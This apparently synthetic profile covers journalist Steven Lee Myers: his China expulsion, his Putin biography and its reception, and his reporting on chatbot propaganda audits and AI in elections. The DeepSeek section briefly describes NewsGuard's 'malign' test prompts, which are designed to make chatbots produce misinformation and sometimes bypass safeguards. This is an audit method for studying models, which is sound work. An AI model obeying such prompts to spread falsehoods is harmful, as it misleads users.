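# Steven Lee Myers: New York Times foreign correspondent and disinformation reporter

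## A career at The New York Times, from military reporting to the disinformation beat

Steven Lee Myers is an American reporter for The New York Times. He has covered the military and diplomacy, worked in Russia, Iraq and China, and written *The New Tsar*, a biography of the Russian president Vladimir Putin. In 2020 the Chinese government forced him and most of the paper's other Beijing correspondents to leave. Two years later he moved to San Francisco to report on misinformation and disinformation.

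Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false. PEN America's *How did disinformation affect the election?* recounts untrue stories about Kamala Harris's credentials that circulated during the 2024 US campaign. A voter who believed one and repeated it was spreading misinformation. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive people. The Japan Times' *Steven Lee Myers*, a page of his articles, includes an example from the same campaign, a false video that US intelligence agencies traced to Russia.

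Propaganda is one-sided messaging meant to win support for a government or cause, and it can be true. When China ordered American reporters out in March 2020, its official news agency, Xinhua, published a report on discrimination against Chinese journalists in the United States, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China expels at least 13 US journalists in retaliatory move* (2020). Washington had in fact just forced out dozens of them. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state and often hidden, to sway opinion in a target country. Russia ran one in 2016, using an army of trolls to interfere in the US presidential election, according to the radio station WLRN's page *Steven Lee Myers*. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, such as a chatbot that writes news-style articles.

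### Russia, Baghdad and Washington

Myers joined the Times in about 1989, judging from Penguin Random House's *Steven Lee Myers*, an author note of about 2015 that lists 26 years at the paper. According to that note, he spent seven of those years in Russia, while Putin was consolidating power, and two in Baghdad, where he ran the bureau as the American war wound down. An author note on the Miami Book Fair site, which also presents the finished biography, lists 22 years at the paper and only five in Russia, so both his starting year and the length of his time in Russia are uncertain.

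By September 2010 he was running the Baghdad bureau. That month a programme on WNYC, the New York public radio station, consulted him after an Iraqi soldier killed two American soldiers and wounded nine in the first attack on US troops since President Obama had declared combat operations over. After Iraq he covered the State Department from Washington. He was also a public policy scholar at the Wilson Center, a research institute, and Wilson Center's *Steven Lee Myers* lists the Putin biography as his project there. By about 2015 he was covering national security.

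### The Wuhan article

Myers became Beijing bureau chief around December 2019, just as people in Wuhan were falling ill with a new virus. On 1 February 2020 he and Chris Buckley, a colleague who was reporting from inside the locked-down city, published a reconstruction of the seven weeks between the first symptoms and the lockdown. The full article appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times*, the prize's page on the paper's winning entry. Myers and Buckley drew on two dozen interviews with residents, doctors and officials, as well as government statements and Chinese press reports. Thirteen colleagues contributed reporting and research.

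They found that officials repeatedly chose secrecy and order over warning the public. On 30 December the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang told former classmates in an online chat that seven patients were in quarantine. Health officials summoned him in the middle of the night, and three days later the police made him sign a statement that his warning was illegal. When the first patient died in January, the authorities took two days to disclose it. They also left out that his wife had developed symptoms five days after he did, a strong hint that the virus passed between people, since she had never been to the food market where officials located the outbreak. While the city and provincial legislatures held their annual meetings, the health commission kept reporting no new infections in its daily bulletins. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, an epidemiologist whom Beijing had sent to Wuhan, finally confirmed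 human transmission on state television. The lockdown followed three days later.

Much of this chronology is hard to dispute because it comes from officials' own dated statements. Other parts have weaker support, such as the account of officials telling doctors not to write "viral pneumonia" on their reports, which comes from an anonymous complaint on a government website. The article's largest claim, that the government lost one of its best chances to prevent an epidemic, is a counterfactual that rests on the judgement of public health experts. Wuhan's mayor accepted responsibility for the delay but said that national law let him release information only with authorisation. If he was right, Beijing shares the blame for the delay.

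Global Times, a tabloid with ties to the Chinese state, accused Buckley of misrepresenting China's efforts. Buckley replied, in an interview with the former CNN correspondent Mike Chinoy, that Chinese outlets had reported many of the same facts. In *Expulsion!*, Chinoy (2023) names Paul Mozur as Buckley's co-author and dates the article to 7 February. Chinoy probably credited Mozur by mistake, since the passage he quotes matches the text on the Pulitzer page, which is credited to Buckley and Myers.

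The article was part of the entry that won the Times the Pulitzer Prize for public service on 11 June 2021. It was a staff prize, and Myers contributed one article to the entry. Much of the entry dealt with the United States, including a county-by-county database of cases (Poynter, 2021). Late in 2020, the Times and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica had used more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos to trace how the Chinese government played down the virus. Those documents gave firmer support to the pattern Buckley and Myers had pieced together largely from interviews and public statements.

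### The expulsion of March 2020

Foreign reporters in China need government press credentials to work and stay there. In early 2020 these credentials became a weapon in a dispute between China and the United States. On 18 February the US State Department designated five Chinese state media organisations as "foreign missions". The next day China announced that it would expel three Wall Street Journal correspondents, citing the headline of an opinion piece that called China the "real sick man of Asia". On 2 March the United States limited the five organisations to 100 visas for Chinese staff, down from 160.

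On 17 March, China responded by giving American journalists at the Times, the Journal and The Washington Post whose credentials expired that year ten days to hand them in. It also barred them from working in Hong Kong or Macao. China required the three papers, Time magazine and Voice of America to report in writing on their staff, finances and property in the country. Dean Baquet, then executive editor of the Times, called the decision "especially irresponsible" during a pandemic.

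Myers learned of it from a phone call shortly after midnight. He told ChinaFile that August that it felt "like having the legs knocked out of a table". He had ten days to leave while countries were closing their borders. The authorities also targeted the bureau's local employees. At least seven Chinese nationals at US news organisations received dismissal orders within two days, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Beijing dismisses Chinese news assistants working for U.S. bureaus* (2020). Myers told Chinoy that the Times lost three, including an office manager who did no journalism, and called it "an orchestrated campaign against us".

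China's foreign ministry presented the expulsions as reciprocity, but they may also have been a chance to get rid of troublesome reporters. The choice of individuals does look mechanical. *Reporting after removal* (2024), by Matt DeButts and Jennifer Pan of Stanford University, found no link between who had to leave and who had reported on the virus or from Wuhan; the expelled reporters had their employers and visa dates in common. The choice of employers is harder to explain as reciprocity. Journalists whom Chinoy interviewed pointed out that these were the American organisations with the money for long investigations, and that China left the television networks alone. Buckley's case doesn't fit well either. He is Australian, so the order against US citizens did not cover him, yet he had to leave on 8 May after the authorities refused to renew his visa, according to Reporters Without Borders'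 *RSF denounces China's expulsion of NYT correspondent who reported extensively on Covid-19*. Ian Johnson, one of the expelled Times writers, thought Washington had hurt its own interests by giving Beijing an excuse to expel them.

Counts of the expelled journalists differ. The day after the announcement, the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *FCCC statement on expulsions from China of journalists of three U.S. newspapers* (2020) put the number at at least 13. DeButts and Pan counted 16, and the club later counted at least 18 for the first half of the year. ChinaFile reported that the number of credentialed Times reporters fell from ten to two. DeButts and Pan start from nine and find that 78 per cent had to leave, so their count also ends at two.

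### What the paper lost

Myers went to Seoul and ran China coverage from there. He could no longer report stories such as one about the Yangtze River, where the government had banned commercial fishing after some 5,000 years. He had wanted to find out how the ban would change the social ties of people who fished for a living. "I can't do that story sitting here," he said. The bureau worked around some of the limits. Raymond Zhong, another of the expelled reporters, used a freelance photographer's help to write a colourful profile of a swimwear-making town without going there. Still, Myers told Chinoy that reporters were again covering China from outside, "peeking in windows and looking over the fence".

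Yet DeButts and Pan looked for damage in the published coverage and found none. They collected more than 32,000 stories about China that 16 English-language news organisations published between January 2019 and November 2021. Three of the organisations had lost reporters in the March order, while the other 13, including Reuters, the BBC and CNN, had not. DeButts and Pan used a method called generalised synthetic control, which takes the monthly trends common to the unaffected outlets, measures how each of the three papers had tracked those trends before the expulsions, and uses that relationship to project the paper's later coverage. The estimated effect is the difference between that projection and what the paper published.

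If the expulsions had chilled coverage, the two researchers expected to see some of the following:

- more stories prompted by official acts and announcements
- a friendlier tone, or fewer distinct sources
- fewer stories about China, or less reaction to them on Facebook

None of these appeared at the usual level of statistical significance. The share of stories prompted by official institutions fell by about nine percentage points (p = 0.07), whereas a chill would have raised it. The three papers published fewer stories about China, but they also published fewer stories overall, and China's share held steady. However, the share of stories with several authors or a credit for extra help rose by about ten points (p = 0.04), as one would expect if editors were putting more people on each story to make up for lost access. At the Times the rise seems to have started slightly before the expulsions,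 so it is weak evidence of a response to them.

DeButts and Pan acknowledge that, with only three affected papers, their study could easily miss a modest chilling effect. Their software for judging tone agreed with human coders only 64 per cent of the time. The method is meant to remove shocks that hit every outlet, but Covid restrictions may also have kept reporters at the comparison outlets from travelling, which would make the three papers' loss look smaller than it would in a normal year.

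More importantly, the study hardly measures the loss Myers complained about, that of reporting on the spot. If a reporter in Seoul drops the Yangtze story and writes a different one with as many sources and a similar tone, every number stays the same. DeButts and Pan mention expelled reporters who had put off human-interest stories. They argue that if this had happened on a large scale, official announcements would have prompted a larger share of the coverage. That is a fair point, though Zhong's swimwear profile suggests how a paper can keep up its share of unofficial stories without sending anyone to the place. So the study is decent evidence only against a broad decline in the first 20 months. Other expelled reporters described the same loss as Myers did. Gerry Shih of the Post told Chinoy that the "slices of life" had gone out of the window.

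DeButts and Pan also warn that harm could come later, as people with experience inside China move on. By 2023, only four of the nine Times correspondents they had counted there in 2020 still covered the country, though all nine still worked for the paper.

### The expulsion of Vivian Wang in 2026

In November 2021 the two governments agreed to resume issuing journalists' visas, and a few American correspondents went in, including Vivian Wang of the Times, who had co-written the earliest article in the Pulitzer entry while in Hong Kong. She worked in Beijing from 2022, according to the Taipei Times (2026). China ordered her out in February 2026. She was one of the paper's last two correspondents in the country and the first journalist from a US outlet to be expelled since 2020, according to The Wire China, as relayed by Roush (2026) in *China expelled NYTimes journalist after Taiwan president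 spoke at DealBook summit*.

The reason Chinese officials gave the paper was a recorded interview with Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, featured at the Times's DealBook Summit in December 2025. The host had called Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, a country. Wang had no part in the event. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated the complaint in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 1, 2026*. He also said, without giving an example, that Wang had "a track record of deceiving people into unknowingly taking interviews" and that this broke the rules for foreign journalists.

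Joseph Kahn, the Times's executive editor, called the expulsion wrong and Wang's reporting accurate and even-handed. In a statement quoted in Mediaite's *NYT Calls for Reinstatement of Journalist Expelled From China as US Retaliates*, he said it followed a campaign of harassment and threats over her work on the security apparatus and the handling of Covid. The Times also reported that officials had complained about her coverage for months. Two people who spoke to The Wire China thought the Lai interview was probably a pretext. The interview does seem to have been a factor, since China also refused visas for new reporters to the news agency Agence France-Presse after it interviewed Lai in March. But Lin's second charge suggests that Wang's reporting also contributed to her expulsion.

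On 29 May the Trump administration revoked the visa of a Xinhua reporter in the United States. A State Department official said Washington would not accept Chinese attempts to silence US media or the lack of reciprocity, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Xinhua reporter's visa revoked in retaliation for NY Times reporter's expulsion* (2026). The Times said it does not ask governments to interfere with any journalist's work and urged both sides to "reverse this deterioration in journalist access", the Associated Press reported in *US and China trade journalist expulsions in tit-for-tat moves*.

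### The move to the disinformation beat

Myers had left the China beat four years before that. In 2022 three editors on the paper's business and technology desks told staff that he was joining their group, in a memo published by the business journalism site Talking Biz News. He would live in San Francisco and cover misinformation in the United States and abroad. Before he formally started, he and Stuart Thompson had written about the falsehoods the Kremlin was using to defend its invasion of Ukraine. Tiffany Hsu soon joined them, as a second memo on Talking Biz News announced. PEN America's profile *Tiffany Hsu* gives an idea of what the beat covers: conspiracy theories, influence campaigns and deepfakes, as well as defences against them such as fact-checking and tools for detecting AI-made content.

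The editors argued for Myers mostly on his experience covering two governments. They called him an expert on China and, citing his years in Moscow and his book, on the Kremlin. Adrienne Carter, who had edited him in Asia, described him as "a natural skeptic" who had long covered disinformation and propaganda in both "their analog and digital forms". Staff announcements are meant to praise people, so the adjectives count for little, but the argument from his career is reasonable. In Wuhan, he and Buckley had compared what officials told the public with what doctors and patients knew, and much of the new job would involve similar comparisons.

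## The New Tsar: how the Putin biography was made and received

Myers's editors cited his book *The New Tsar: The Rise and Reign of Vladimir Putin* as proof of his Kremlin expertise. Knopf published it in September 2015. (The 2018 BBC documentary *Putin: The New Tsar* is a separate work.) The book begins with the siege of Leningrad in 1941 and ends with Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the war in eastern Ukraine. Myers argues that Putin came to power largely by accident and has governed in the belief that only he can hold off chaos.

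### Sources and access

Myers drew on his years as a Moscow correspondent, interviews, memoirs and published records. Stephen Kotkin, a historian and biographer of Stalin, praised the "impressively wide range of materials" in a review on the Hoover Institution site. He noted revealing quotations from both lifelong loyalists and insiders who had broken with Putin. Oksana Ingle (2016) wrote in *'The New Tsar'*, a review for the Charleston newspaper The Post and Courier, that the endnotes and bibliography run to about 80 pages. Ingle, who grew up in Leningrad, thought the fact-finding was accurate.

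Myers had no private access to Putin, however. Andrew Meier, another former Moscow correspondent, complained in Bookforum that readers see only the scenes the Kremlin staged. For Putin's early life, biographers depend heavily on *First Person*, a book of interviews with him published in spring 2000. Of the 63 notes to Myers's first chapter, 27 cite it. Meier calls *First Person* campaign propaganda, but also the most informative book on Putin so far. The three interviewers were handpicked, and one rose to the top of the Kremlin's press operation.

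More access might not have helped much, since *First Person* was already a product of access. The lack of independent records is a bigger problem. As a KGB officer in Dresden, Putin would have written reports on the crisis in East Germany, which might show what he thought at the time. But Myers explained in a radio interview, The Diane Rehm Show's *Steven Lee Myers The New Tsar* (2015), that the officers there said they had burned many of their files. Without such papers, a biographer can often establish what Putin did and later said about it, but can only infer what he believed.

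An essay in The New York Review of Books criticised the book's sourcing most harshly. The essay is about how easily reporters in Moscow absorb the official version, and the reviewer's grandmother had censored foreign correspondents' dispatches under Stalin. Myers opens the book with Putin's father on a reconnaissance mission in November 1941, when a German grenade kills his comrade and fills his own legs with shrapnel. There is no known record of the father telling this story. Myers took the details from a state news agency and Putin's authorised biography, and the reviewer objects that he presented them as fact.

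Myers partly answers this in the same chapter, which WBUR's *New Book Documents Putin's Rise To Power* (2015) reprints in full. He warns that Putin pieced together the family history from overheard fragments and that it "might have been apocryphal in places". But the warning comes after pages of vivid narrative, when most readers will have already believed the grenade story. Myers is more careful with Putin's stories about himself. Putin and his friends remembered him as a rough courtyard brawler, but Myers thinks that, given his size, he was more likely bullied.

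### From Leningrad to Crimea

Putin grew up in a 180-square-foot room in a communal flat, the only surviving child of parents who had lost two sons. Judo and a Soviet form of wrestling gave him discipline. At almost 16 he saw *The Shield and the Sword*, a film about a Soviet spy among the Nazis that came out while the KGB was trying to improve its image. "The propaganda accomplished its aims," Myers writes. Putin walked into the KGB's Leningrad headquarters to volunteer. An officer told him the service did not take volunteers and suggested law school, so he studied law. Myers thinks the law appealed to him because it imposed rules and order, which he came to respect more than any ideology.

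The KGB recruited Putin in his fourth year at university and eventually posted him to Dresden. In late 1989, after the Berlin Wall had fallen, protesters there stormed the headquarters of the Stasi, the East German secret police. Some of them crossed the street to the KGB villa, where Putin was the senior officer present, with four others under him by Myers's best reconstruction. Putin called the Soviet military for help and was told that nothing could be done without orders and that "Moscow is silent". He went out alone and unarmed and told the crowd, in German, that his men had orders to shoot. His men had no such orders, but the crowd left.

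Myers believes Putin never forgot that a mob had taken over that night and that the state he served had failed him. One of Putin's oldest friends told Myers that Putin almost blamed himself for the way the Soviet Union abandoned its allies. The evidence for the confrontation is fairly good, since Myers spoke to someone who was in the crowd. What it meant to Putin is less certain, because the evidence for that comes mostly from what he and his friends said later, when the story had become useful to him.

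Back in Leningrad, soon renamed St Petersburg, Putin became a deputy to the mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, one of the new Russia's early democrats. City lawmakers investigated a bungled deal he had arranged to export more than $120 million worth of raw materials in exchange for food, according to *20 years under Putin*, Ezekiel Pfeifer's review of the book. In 1996 another deputy ran against Sobchak and won. Putin called the man a Judas and was soon out of work. That August, Putin's country house burned down.

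Myers's case that Putin rose by accident is strongest here. He believes that if Sobchak had won, Putin would have stayed in St Petersburg. Sobchak lost, and a former colleague, Alexei Kudrin, helped Putin find a post in Moscow managing the legal side of the Kremlin's property. Within about two years Putin was running the FSB, the main successor to the KGB. President Boris Yeltsin, ill and afraid of prosecution, wanted a successor who would protect him. Putin had shown that he would in 1997, when he got his old patron Sobchak out to Paris on a chartered plane while investigators were pursuing the former mayor. When Yeltsin offered to make him prime minister in August 1999, Putin replied that he was not ready. By New Year's Eve he was acting president, and he granted Yeltsin immunity.

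A war in Chechnya, a breakaway republic in southern Russia, made Putin popular in between. Bombs in apartment buildings had killed nearly 300 people that autumn, and the government blamed Chechen separatists. Some writers, including the journalist David Satter, are convinced that the security services planted the bombs to justify the war. A second essay in The New York Review of Books, from September 2016, points out that Myers sets out the disturbing evidence but withholds judgement. That choice is defensible, but it leaves a major question unanswered in the biography. If Satter is right, Putin's rise owed much less to chance than Myers suggests.

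In office, Putin brought the three main television networks under state control in less than a year. His government jailed the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky and took over his company, Yukos. After terrorists seized a school in Beslan in 2004, Putin gave himself the power to appoint regional governors. In The National Interest's *A Portrait of the Russian President*, Rachel Bauman follows Myers's account of how events hardened Putin. The Iraq war confirmed his suspicion that the United States wanted to dictate to everyone else. The Orange Revolution of 2004, when Ukrainian crowds overturned a result he had wanted, left him with a grudge. He answered the Moscow protests of 2011 and 2012 with heavy fines and tighter laws. When Ukrainians drove out their president in 2014, Myers argues, Putin took it as a humiliating defeat and set out to punish the country by dismembering it. Myers writes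 that Putin "seized Crimea because he could" and that he thought a superpower had the right to do so.

Myers argues that Putin's motive stayed much the same. On the radio, Myers described it as a mission "to right the state and to stop the chaos". But Putin's idea of what counted as chaos widened, from separatist war to street protest to a neighbour's choice of allies, and so did what he was willing to do about it. Myers attributes that change to particular shocks, Putin's own decisions and power itself. Friends of Putin who tried to explain it could only say "Power changes people", according to *The New Tsar*, a US Department of Defense study guide to the book.

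A remark by Putin supports the idea that he changed. He once admitted that strict order imposed with an iron fist could seem attractive even to him, but warned that the fist "would very quickly begin to strangle us". Kotkin dates the remark to 2002, while The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'The New Tsar'* (2015) places it in Putin's years as the mayor's aide. Either way, he saw the danger before doing most of what Myers describes, unless he was only saying what a democrat was supposed to say.

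### What the reviewers disputed

The publisher's page for Myers's *The New Tsar* (2015) quotes the warmest reviews. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist who writes on Russia, called it the strongest biography of Putin to date. He particularly liked how Myers showed chance events and Putin's "own degeneration" leading to the Ukraine crisis. Gal Beckerman called it the most informative and extensive so far in English and agreed that Putin sees himself as "the last one standing between order and chaos". The publisher picked these excerpts to sell the book, and Beckerman was writing in Myers's own newspaper, but several less friendly reviewers also thought it thorough.

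The reviewers' main complaint was that Putin remains elusive. Meier called him a cipher, and Publishers Weekly's *The New Tsar* (2015) found only "a shadowy picture". The reviewer for Prospect enjoyed the rare intimate moments, such as a teenage kiss during a game of spin the bottle, but wanted more analysis and less chronology. Yet the first New York Review essay accuses Myers of presuming to know too much about people's inner lives, at least in the case of Dmitry Medvedev, who was president from 2008 to 2012 while Putin served as prime minister. Myers portrays Medvedev as a real rival whom Putin pushed aside, and describes Medvedev's feelings without saying how he knows them. The essay counters with the two men's public statement that they had agreed on the handover long before. That is odd evidence to use in an essay about the unreliability of official sources, but Myers should have supported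 his account of Medvedev's feelings.

The essay's criticism of Myers's vocabulary is more convincing. He writes that masked agents "arrested" a Russian activist in Ukraine, and that the activist then "claimed" they had kidnapped him. Russian police have no right to arrest anyone in Ukraine, so it was a kidnapping regardless of what the activist said.

Publishers Weekly also found the book "too narrowly focused", with too little history to explain why Russians liked Putin. Kotkin objected that Myers quotes with approval a letter from Khodorkovsky saying that Putin was more liberal and democratic than 70 per cent of the population, but can't back this up because he doesn't examine Russian society. Ross Carstens (2016), in *Explaining Russia Through Putin*, likewise criticised the book for leaving out what Putin's rule did to ordinary people. Myers does explain some of the appeal. He says that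 Putin seemed untainted by the scandals of the Yeltsin years, and that many Russians associated democracy with the poverty and disorder of the 1990s. But he mostly asserts this, so it doesn't answer the objection.

A related objection is that institutions explain more than character does. The 2016 essay discusses Myers's book alongside one by the political scientist Vladimir Gel'man, who argues that Russia's leaders maximise their power and that almost nothing in the system stops them. Yeltsin had already sent tanks against an elected parliament and rewritten the constitution without being punished. This seems right, but a biography is still useful because a president's fears and grudges matter more when nothing restrains him. Gel'man's argument does weaken one inference a reader might draw from Myers, that Russia would have become a democracy if Sobchak had won in 1996, because somebody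 else would have inherited the same unchecked office.

Several reviewers disliked the title. Kotkin said Putin is no tsar because nobody knows who would succeed him. Bauman thought Myers's own evidence made Putin look like a Soviet general secretary. He also thought Myers reached his thesis only at the very end, where he describes a new Russia with the instincts of both the Soviet Union and the tsarist empire. Myers has said he was thinking of Putin's announcement in 2011 that he would return to the presidency, after which Myers believed even the pretence of democracy was gone.

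The reviewers disagreed about how readable the book is. Ingle warned that the average reader would get bogged down in detail, while Meier found it surprisingly gripping. The first chapter gives some support to both views. It describes the siege and the rats in the apartment building, but also includes details such as a coat that Putin wore for fifteen years and the car his mother won in a lottery.

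### The portrait after February 2022

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a hard test for Myers's portrait of Putin from seven years earlier, and part of it holds up well. In 2015 Myers said that Putin sincerely believed the Ukrainian uprising was a foreign coup and could not imagine that popular dissent was genuine. Someone who believes that will expect Ukrainians to put up little fight for their government. The political scientist Ivan Krastev, interviewed in GZERO Media's *Putin's mistakes have characterized the war in Ukraine*, also thinks Putin's misjudgement of Ukraine went deeper than the failures on the battlefield.

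The claim that Putin followed no fixed plan also has some support. Meduza's *On the fourth anniversary of Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026) raises the question of why he didn't try to take Kyiv in 2014, when there was no Ukrainian army to stop him and most Ukrainians did not yet regard Russia as an enemy. If he had always meant to take the country, that would have been the time to do it. Perhaps he wanted to but feared the Western response. Susan Glasser, who co-wrote an earlier book on Putin's Russia, told Vazha Tavberidze of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that the West had spent 15 to 20 years giving way to him, so he could reasonably expect it to do so again. Her explanation is plausible whether or not he had long wanted to take Ukraine, so the events of 2014 can't settle whether he had a fixed plan.

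The idea of Putin as a man holding off chaos explains the 2022 invasion less well. In 2014 a crowd had just driven out a Ukrainian president Putin relied on, but there was no comparable upheaval in Kyiv in early 2022. In The Dispatch's *Understanding Vladimir Putin's Russia*, Glasser offers a simpler motive, that Putin wants to be remembered as the restorer of a great empire, and "empire needs territory". Myers had seen some of this when he read Putin's lament for the Soviet Union as grief for a historical Russia whose people now lived on the wrong side of new borders. But he also told radio listeners that Putin's mission was not to put the Soviet Union back together, "as many people feared", which now sounds too reassuring. One could save the thesis by saying that Putin regarded an independent, Western-leaning Ukraine as chaos in itself, but then almost any aggression would fit it, and it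 would explain very little.

Myers thought that Putin meant what he said about Ukraine and NATO, and told a radio host, "He sees it this way." A newer biography, *Le Tsar en personne*, by the exiled Russian journalists Roman Badanine and Mikhaïl Roubine, challenges this view. It draws on hundreds of interviews and concludes that Putin's convictions matter little compared with his despotism and enrichment. If this is right, his talk of order is mostly an excuse for keeping power.

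Other explanations depend less on Putin. Kotkin, in an interview that the Association of European Journalists reposted, described Russia as unable to either give up its ambition to be the greatest power or achieve it. The journalist Lucian Kim argued in the Meduza interview that a generational clash over Soviet nostalgia made the war possible. To weigh that explanation against Putin's grievances, a reader would need the account of Russian society that Kotkin and Carstens found missing from Myers's book.

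## Reports on AI: chatbot tests, election counts and persuasion experiments

Much of Myers's reporting on AI starts from other people's measurements, whereas in Wuhan and for the Putin biography he had to establish for himself what had happened. The quality of this AI reporting therefore depends on those measurements and how carefully he describes them. Three articles from 2025 relied on a company's test of a chatbot, a panel's count of reported cases, and a pair of controlled experiments.

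### The DeepSeek audit

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot in January 2025, and within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's store. At the end of that month, Myers wrote in *DeepSeek's Answers Include Chinese Propaganda, Researchers Say* that the chatbot's answers would "largely reflect the worldview of the Chinese Communist Party".

His main evidence came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a database of false claims in circulation. To audit a chatbot, NewsGuard asks it about claims from the database and counts how often it debunks the claim, repeats it or gives no real answer. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes the three prompts that NewsGuard writes for each claim. The "innocent" prompt is a neutral question about the claim. The "leading" prompt presents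 the claim as true and requests details. The "malign" prompt is designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing its safeguards. The score therefore depends on the choice of claims and the mix of prompts as well as on the chatbot.

Myers reported that, in a NewsGuard audit, DeepSeek's answers mirrored China's official views 80 per cent of the time, and that a third of the answers contained explicit falsehoods spread by Chinese officials. NewsGuard's page on the audit, *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine* (Wang, Sadeghi and Lin, 2025), gives 60 per cent and 35 per cent. It is unclear why the first figure differs. The audit used a small sample of 15 false claims. The page doesn't give the number of prompts, but at the usual three per claim there would have been 45, and the gap between 60 and 80 per cent would be nine answers.

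For the second figure, Wang and colleagues counted how often DeepSeek advanced foreign disinformation of any kind. Ten of their 15 claims were Russian or Iranian, so Myers was wrong to attribute all the falsehoods to Chinese officials unless those officials had also taken up many of those claims.

NewsGuard also tested ten Western chatbots, though on only three of the claims, and none of them adopted Beijing's point of view. That is some evidence that the official framing was peculiar to DeepSeek, but other chatbots also repeated falsehoods. The day before, NewsGuard had published a separate audit on general news topics, *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent 'Fail Rate'* (Wang, Lin and Sadeghi, 2025). DeepSeek repeated false claims in 30 per cent of its answers and gave non-answers in another 53 per cent, while the ten Western chatbots failed 62 per cent of the time on average. DeepSeek did badly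 mostly because it dodged questions. Its 30 per cent was one of the better scores for repeating falsehoods, which ranged from about 3 to 80 per cent across the 11 chatbots, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek chatbot fails fact checking test just like other chatbots*.

In one of Myers's examples of this dodging, NewsGuard asked DeepSeek about the baseless claim that Ukrainians had staged the 2022 massacre of civilians at Bucha, near Kyiv. DeepSeek replied that Beijing always kept to "the principles of objectivity and fairness" and would not comment without conclusive evidence. The Times had itself obtained video and call records showing that the killers were Russian. The paper also asked the chatbot its own questions about the war and about China's handling of Covid, and got similar answers. Myers doesn't say how many questions the paper asked or how it worded them, so this shows only that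 some prompts besides NewsGuard's also produced such answers.

A much larger test gives a different picture. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, took 1,200 stories from Chinese-language news and turned each into a general question without names, places or dates. A story about layoffs at one factory, for instance, would become a question about the effects of corporate downsizing. They put every question to DeepSeek-R1 and to OpenAI's o3-mini-high in three written forms, which made 7,200 answers. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, labelled the answers, and a human annotator checked samples and mostly agreed with it. These are the shares it labelled as Chinese state propaganda:

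| Language of the question | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) | 6.83% | 4.83% |
| Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) | 2.42% | 1.58% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% |

For an English speaker with ordinary questions, that is one answer in 1,200, which is hard to reconcile with Myers's opening sentence. However, Huang and colleagues had removed the details that trigger censorship, such as Xi Jinping's name or the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek's rate rose to 23 per cent on geopolitics in Simplified Chinese. The two tests are compatible if DeepSeek follows the official line on contested international news but seldom brings it into other subjects in English. Myers's opening sentence covers those other subjects too, although his numbers are only about contested news.

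He attributed DeepSeek's behaviour to Chinese censorship rules and the chatbot's built-in guardrails. Later work suggests that the training text matters too. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Nature study in which researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. The researchers also trained an open model from Meta on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. In nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, the retrained model's answer was more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. State media in the training text can therefore bias a chatbot even if its developer is not following censorship rules.

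Refusals, however, look like censorship. In August 2026 NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on pro-China false claims. They failed to debunk the claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western chatbots (Lin and Blachez, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, 2026). The Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24 per cent of the time and the Western ones 0.5 per cent (Mediaweek, *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users*, 2026). If refusals are not counted as failures, the gap shrinks to roughly 29 per cent against 24.

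The same month, the American public radio network NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NPR and NewsGuard had written 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and put them in English to the six chatbots most used in the United States. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than traditional search engines. NPR called this surprisingly good, but a few weeks earlier NewsGuard had presented almost the same performance as a warning, when Lin and Blachez found that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China claims 24 per cent of the time in English. NPR didn't test DeepSeek, so its result doesn't contradict Myers's article. In NewsGuard's July audit, DeepSeek repeated false claims 30 per cent of the time in English, not far above the average, and 50 per cent in Mandarin.

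### Counting AI in elections

In June 2025 Myers and Thompson made the larger claim, in *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy*, that AI had begun to affect election results. They cited the International Panel on the Information Environment, an organisation of scientists based in Switzerland, which found that AI had played some part in more than 80 per cent of 2024's elections and documented 215 instances. According to the Irish Times reprint, *'Really scary territory'* (2025), candidates used AI for themselves in a quarter of the cases, for example to translate speeches into local dialects, while AI played a harmful role in 69 per cent.

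These numbers show that AI use in elections had become normal, but not how much it mattered. An election with one cloned voice presumably counts towards the 80 per cent just as much as one with thousands of fakes. The panel took its cases from government statements, research and news reports, and a deepfake of a candidate is far more likely to make the news than a translated leaflet. The 69 per cent therefore probably overstates the harmful share of campaigns' use of AI. The count also doesn't show how many voters saw the AI material.

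In November 2024 Calin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election. Officials said a Russian influence operation using AI had tainted the vote, and a court annulled it. In the article's boldest claim, Myers and Thompson wrote that AI had "played a decisive role in the outcome", which they said had never happened before in a major election.

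They don't support this well. They describe a covert operation that coordinated inauthentic accounts on TikTok but never say what AI did in it. They quote a Romanian professor on how fast the content spread, a point about distribution. The one specific fake they cite, a video in which Donald Trump seems to criticise Romania's leaders, comes from the rerun in May 2025. According to Global Issues' *Romania's Electoral Crisis* (2025), the rerun also brought AI-generated smears against Nicusor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, who still won with almost 54 per cent of the vote.

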